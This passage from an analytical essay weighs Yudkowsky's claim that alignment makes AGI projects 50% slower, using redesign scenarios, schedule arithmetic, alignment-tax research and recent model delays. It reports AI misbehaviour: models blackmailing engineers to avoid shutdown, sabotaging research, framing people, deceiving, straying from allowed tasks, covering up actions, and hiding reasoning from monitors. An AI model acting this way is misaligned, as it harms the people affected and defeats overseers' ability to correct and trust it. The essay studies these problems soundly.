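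### Discoveries that force a redesign

A careful project also has to allow for unforeseen problems. Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* describes an imaginary team that has built its system as fast as it reasonably could and now has to make it safe. Much like today's leading systems, the system relies heavily on neural networks and on training all its parts together. Soares lists 17 kinds of discovery that might force a redesign.

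In case (a), the team wants alarms that go off when the system has certain kinds of thoughts. But the thoughts arise from many scattered parts, or the system keeps changing the internal language it thinks in, so no simple program can classify them. The team has to rebuild the system so that it can collect and read the thoughts.

In case (b), the team stops the system from thinking hard about geopolitics, and it can no longer think at all. The programmers later find that one part of the system had been managing an essential internal resource by getting another part to consider hypothetical questions about geopolitics.

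In case (c), the programmers want the system to work towards a nanofabricator, a machine for building things at the molecular scale. Until now they have set its goals only by rewarding it over huge amounts of data, and they have few examples of things that are almost nanofabricators. They need to find the right concept inside the system and make the system pursue it, but they have no way to do either.

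Soares expected such repairs to be slow because the team would be changing a large system with many delicate connections. He wrote that adding a feature to Twitter is much harder than adding one to a simple copy of Twitter written in an afternoon. The team also can't just remove symptoms, because its alarms would eventually stop while the underlying problem remained. He guessed "many months" for several repairs but gave no exact figures.

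Suppose each redesign takes four months and all other work has to wait. A corner-cutting project that needs 24 months makes none of them. Three redesigns bring the careful project to 36 months, exactly 50% longer. They would also use up the one-year lead that Yudkowsky wanted a good project to have. The number needed depends on the length of the corner-cutting project:

| Corner-cutting project | Extra time required | Four-month redesigns needed |
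|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 3 |
| 36 months | 18 months | 5 |
| 48 months or more | 24 months | 6 |

Three redesigns are quite plausible. If each of Soares's 17 cases had an independent 15% chance of happening, the chance of three or more would be about 48%. But the cases aren't independent. Many of them would happen because nobody understands the system's internals, so one redesign might solve several. The corner-cutting team may also have to make some of the repairs. If it needs one of the three redesigns, its project takes 28 months instead of 24, and the careful team's project, at 36 months, takes only 29% longer.

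Soares later called the list narrow and obviously the work of one person on one day, and warned readers not to treat it as representative. He thought the main problems would come earlier. The team would have an enormous mass of numbers it couldn't interpret, and its tools might give it glimpses of the system planning to kill everyone. The team would not know how to change this, and training the system until the glimpses stopped would mostly teach the system to hide such thoughts. If he is right, the example above is far too optimistic, and perhaps no number of four-month redesigns would give the careful project its 25% chance of success.

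### If the list is wrong

On Arbital, Yudkowsky says that his conclusion does not depend much on his own list of precautions, because anyone with a concrete plan for aligning an AGI will have some list of methods that restrict the design and take more work. He expects one of the important ideas to need 500% more work than planned, or to require solving a deep problem in AI. He argues that alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice, because the software has to work the first time.

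It is indeed hard to imagine a successful plan without any costly precautions, unless alignment is trivial. But the effect of a 500% overrun depends on how large the component was. If its planned time was a fraction s of the corner-cutting project's schedule, and all of it lay on the serial path, the overrun adds 5s:

5s ≥ 0.5 only if s ≥ 0.1

The overrun alone therefore adds 50% only if the component was at least 10% of the serial path. In a 24-month project, that would be a component planned for 2.4 months that took 14.4. A component planned for two weeks would overrun by ten weeks, adding only about 10%. The two-year cap makes the test easier to meet in long projects, so in a ten-year project, a component planned for about five months would be enough.

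If the corner-cutting team skips the component entirely, its planned time also counts toward the delay, and the share of the schedule it must fill falls to about 8%. By the COCOMO II formula, however, six times as much work takes only about 1.8 times as long. The overrun then adds only 0.8s, and the component would have to fill more than 60% of the schedule to delay the project by half. That formula suits routine programming much better than a deep research problem, where extra people may not help at all.

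So Yudkowsky's conclusion can still hold despite the failure of his list if alignment was already a substantial part of the schedule, or if it includes a research problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Someone who expects alignment to be a small, well-understood addition, as his questioners apparently did, could accept a 500% overrun and still reject the 50% figure.

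## Objections and the evidence from AI development

Yudkowsky made his claim in 2017, before companies sold AI assistants that can hold a conversation and do office work. Developers now spend a good deal of effort on making those assistants behave well, and people who doubt his claim can cite that work as evidence. Most of their objections suggest a shorter delay than he expected, but there is also a case for a longer one.

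### Training that makes models useful

Alignment training makes a language model easier to use. A model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, is awkward to use because it hasn't been trained to help anyone. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. People significantly preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A careless team would presumably want such training too, so its carelessness would save little time.

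The objection is right about training a model to follow instructions. But Yudkowsky counted "real value alignment", not training in obedience, as the extra work. The objection succeeds only if the training that makes a model useful also makes it behave well in situations its trainers did not foresee.

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude 4's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, which had worked well enough for a chatbot but didn't carry over to a model using software tools on its own.

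The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens (short pieces of text) | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
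| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the advice data led to better audit results, although that data looked much less like the tests.

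The best data set was also the smallest, so the training itself took little time. Finding out what had gone wrong, and which data would fix it, took longer. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, and Kutasov and colleagues date the substantial improvement from Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Anthropic was also building more capable models during those roughly six months, so alignment can't have added anything close to that much serial time.

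Other work at Anthropic suggests that developers cannot yet rely on alignment training to carry over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a statement of how a model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values because the documents had described different specs. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

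A team that cut corners would still do some alignment training, but it could skip the audits, the search for causes and the repeated attempts to find training that generalizes. Skipping them would save time, but the experiments don't show that it would save half of a project's schedule.

### Sharing the work among people and machines

Alignment might add a lot of work but little time if enough researchers could share it. Soares addressed this objection in 2022 with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people to a piece doesn't shorten it. The whole project would therefore take 25 years with either 184 researchers or 10,000.

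In this model, if AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. Soares thought the work of observing how existing systems behave was fairly easy to divide among researchers. He expected finding the right concepts to be much slower, because a field may have to build on a bad framework before a new generation can see what is wrong with it.

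One reader objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering can speed up enormously, as it does in wartime. Another participant replied that alignment was not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers could help once someone found the right framework. This reply is reasonable if alignment needs a new framework, but much less of the work has to be serial if developers can improve existing methods by trial and error. Soares made up the 25-year figure for illustration and said his real picture was more complicated.

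AI could shorten even the serial part by thinking faster than people. To reduce 25 years to two, it would have to make that research 12.5 times as fast. The same AI would presumably speed up work on capabilities too. Because the development-time claim never requires more than two extra years, speeding up all the work equally can turn it from true to false. Suppose a corner-cutting project takes ten years and alignment adds three. The claim is true, since three years is more than the two required. If AI makes all the work five times as fast, the project takes two years and alignment adds about seven months. The claim is then false, because it requires one extra year for a two-year project, although alignment is the same share of the work as before. For projects of four years or less, an equal speed-up doesn't change whether the claim is true.

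Leike, by then at Anthropic, thinks AI can do much of this research. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too, and that such a researcher is in sight. During 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the alignment team's research code, took over most of the transcript reading, and learned to run standard experiments mostly by itself.

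In August 2026, Anthropic tested AI on work closer to independent research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI agents that each worked on one of ten failures, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the scores to look for a better method.

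The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and theirs did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

This is good evidence that AI can quickly fix a failure once someone has found a way to measure it. Eight hours is a short time for a human researcher, but the agents would be useful even if people could match them in a month. But Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems where it is hard to tell whether a solution works, such as supervising an AI on tasks that people cannot judge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.

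AI has done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so even the best result is only weak evidence that a model did better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

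Choosing between written proposals is different from discovering a new concept. A model with poor taste could also compensate by trying many more ideas, but only if it can tell which of them succeeded. For now, automation seems most likely to shorten the work that Soares already thought many people could share.

### Costs in money or performance

An aligned system might be ready as soon as an unaligned one but cost more or perform worse. All such disadvantages, including any delay, are usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance. The loss of performance could range from none, which would leave no reason to use an unaligned system, to all of it.

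Only the time component of the alignment tax counts towards Yudkowsky's claim, and it may be small. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* gives the example of iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train AIs to imitate people and then make them far more capable while keeping them aligned. The post describes this as fairly competitive on date, but less so on cost or performance. If that is correct, a careful project using it might finish nearly as early as its rival, but with a more expensive and less capable system.

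Alignment can also take a long time even when it costs relatively little money. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Yet turning GPT-3 into an aligned model took about nine months, because OpenAI had to collect examples, train on them, collect people's comparisons, train again and evaluate the result in sequence, usually with some debugging at each step. Later, when it could reuse code and data, OpenAI needed about three months to produce a fairly good model.

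A nine-month delay satisfies Yudkowsky's formula if the rest of the project took no more than 18 months, and a three-month delay does so if the rest took no more than six. Both figures are upper estimates of the time alignment added, because much of that work also made the models useful. The fall from nine months to three shows that the delay can shrink with practice. Leike warned that this improvement would not last, because the techniques would stop working once models did tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

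Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, offers a way to think about a tax that changes as AI improves. For each level of capability C, there is a level of safety S that a developer needs to avoid disaster. If both are measures of the total work invested, the safety tax is:

safety tax = S / C

Some problems, such as making building materials fire-resistant, have a solution that developers can reuse with little extra work. Once that solution is found, S stops rising and the tax falls as C grows. Other problems, such as computer security, keep changing with the technology, so S keeps rising. Most problems are a mixture of the two. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because weak technology does little harm, then peak while researchers are learning how to make it safe, and finally settle at a lower level. He guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to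 moderately superintelligent.

A sudden peak in the safety tax is harder to deal with than a gradual one. Suppose a developer has put 1,000 researcher-months into capabilities and 50 into safety, a tax of 5%. If a breakthrough then raises the necessary tax to 15%, the developer has to do another 100 researcher-months of safety work before it can safely continue. Fifty researchers could finish in two months if they could divide the work perfectly, but they would need at least a year if it included a year-long experiment. The tax is 15% in both cases, so it doesn't determine how long the delay lasts. Cotton-Barratt recognises this limitation and notes that some safety work may be impossible to start until AI reaches a certain level. Such work would cause the late delay that Yudkowsky feared.

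Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports improvements on all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", though the research paper claims only that the methods largely preserved general capability. The performance tax for these failures was therefore close to zero, and the final training runs took very little time. This is evidence against a long delay from problems that developers already understand. But the training time excludes the time other researchers had spent identifying the failures and building benchmarks for them, and future problems may need the same work again.

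### Knowledge that may not exist yet

The development-time claim could also be too optimistic. It assumes that both projects have the same ideas about capabilities, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will know how to align the resulting system. If the careful project must first make a fundamental discovery, two extra years might be far too few.

By September 2021, Yudkowsky had come to think that leading developers would not have enough time to align a system powerful enough to stop others from building AGI. He told a group of mostly anonymous invitees that even if a few of these developers cooperated, somebody else would build AGI between three months and two years later. He said success would need a "miracle", meaning a positive development that his picture of the problem did not include. Even after a miracle, a minimum amount of work would remain, so he thought developers should keep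 their research private long before AGI was obviously close.

This position is much more pessimistic than the one he defended in 2017, but it doesn't simply support his earlier claim that alignment adds significant development time. If no careful project can succeed without a miracle, there will be no aligned AGI whose development time can be compared with that of an unaligned one. If the miracle happens, the delay depends on how much work remains afterwards.

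Yudkowsky gave a rough idea of that remaining work in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He did not think alignment was impossible in principle. He wrote that if people somehow obtained a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

That remark is somewhat hard to reconcile with the long list of precautions from 2017. If six months is enough with the right ideas, then the tests, approvals and monitoring tools cannot take very long, and most of the delay comes from not having the ideas. The remark also does not settle whether the 50% figure is right, since the textbook might help a careless team too. If that team could build an unaligned superintelligence in four months, the careful team would need 50% longer, but if it needed five months, the careful team would need only 20% longer.

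How much time alignment adds to an AGI project depends heavily on what researchers already know when it begins. A discovery made ten years earlier adds nothing to the schedule, but having to make it once AGI is within reach could add years. Experiments on today's models may supply some of this knowledge early, but they will help less if the most serious problems appear only in much more capable systems, as Yudkowsky expects.

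### Delays to real models

Alignment problems have already delayed a leading model. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). If it replaced the shelved model, customers waited less than two months longer.

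In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a developer would otherwise produce such a model every six months, the wait would lengthen development by 33% to 49%, the top of which is just under Yudkowsky's threshold. If a developer would otherwise produce one every four months, the wait would lengthen development by 49% to 74%.

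Over a longer project, the waits could satisfy the formula by reaching its two-year cap. With six-month cycles, nine waits of 90 days would add more than two years to four and a half years of development, and thirteen waits of 60 days would do the same over six and a half years. But Amodei's figure is a proposed waiting time, not a measurement of how long alignment takes. Developers might finish the necessary work sooner or need far longer than 90 days.

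We cannot tell from these delays whether Yudkowsky was right. To measure how much time alignment added to the development of GPT-6.1 Astra, we would need a company with the same ideas and computers as OpenAI that skipped every precaution and carried on to unlimited superintelligence, and no such company exists. Comparing OpenAI with a less careful competitor would not help much, because the two would also differ in staff, money and technical knowledge. A late release also may not mean slower development, since a company can keep working on the next model while it holds back the current one.

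No one has shown that the released models are aligned in the sense the claim requires. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more positive about current models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he considers most of them "pretty well aligned", but he remains very worried about future ones. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for a significant chance that anybody survives, which is in one way a very low standard. But he applies it to an AGI powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation, and good behaviour in a much weaker assistant is only limited evidence that such an AGI would meet it.

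Developers may also find it increasingly hard to tell whether extra time has made a model safer. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A developer that checks mainly what a model writes could spend months more on alignment and see fewer signs of trouble, without knowing whether the model had become safer or had only stopped showing them in its writing.
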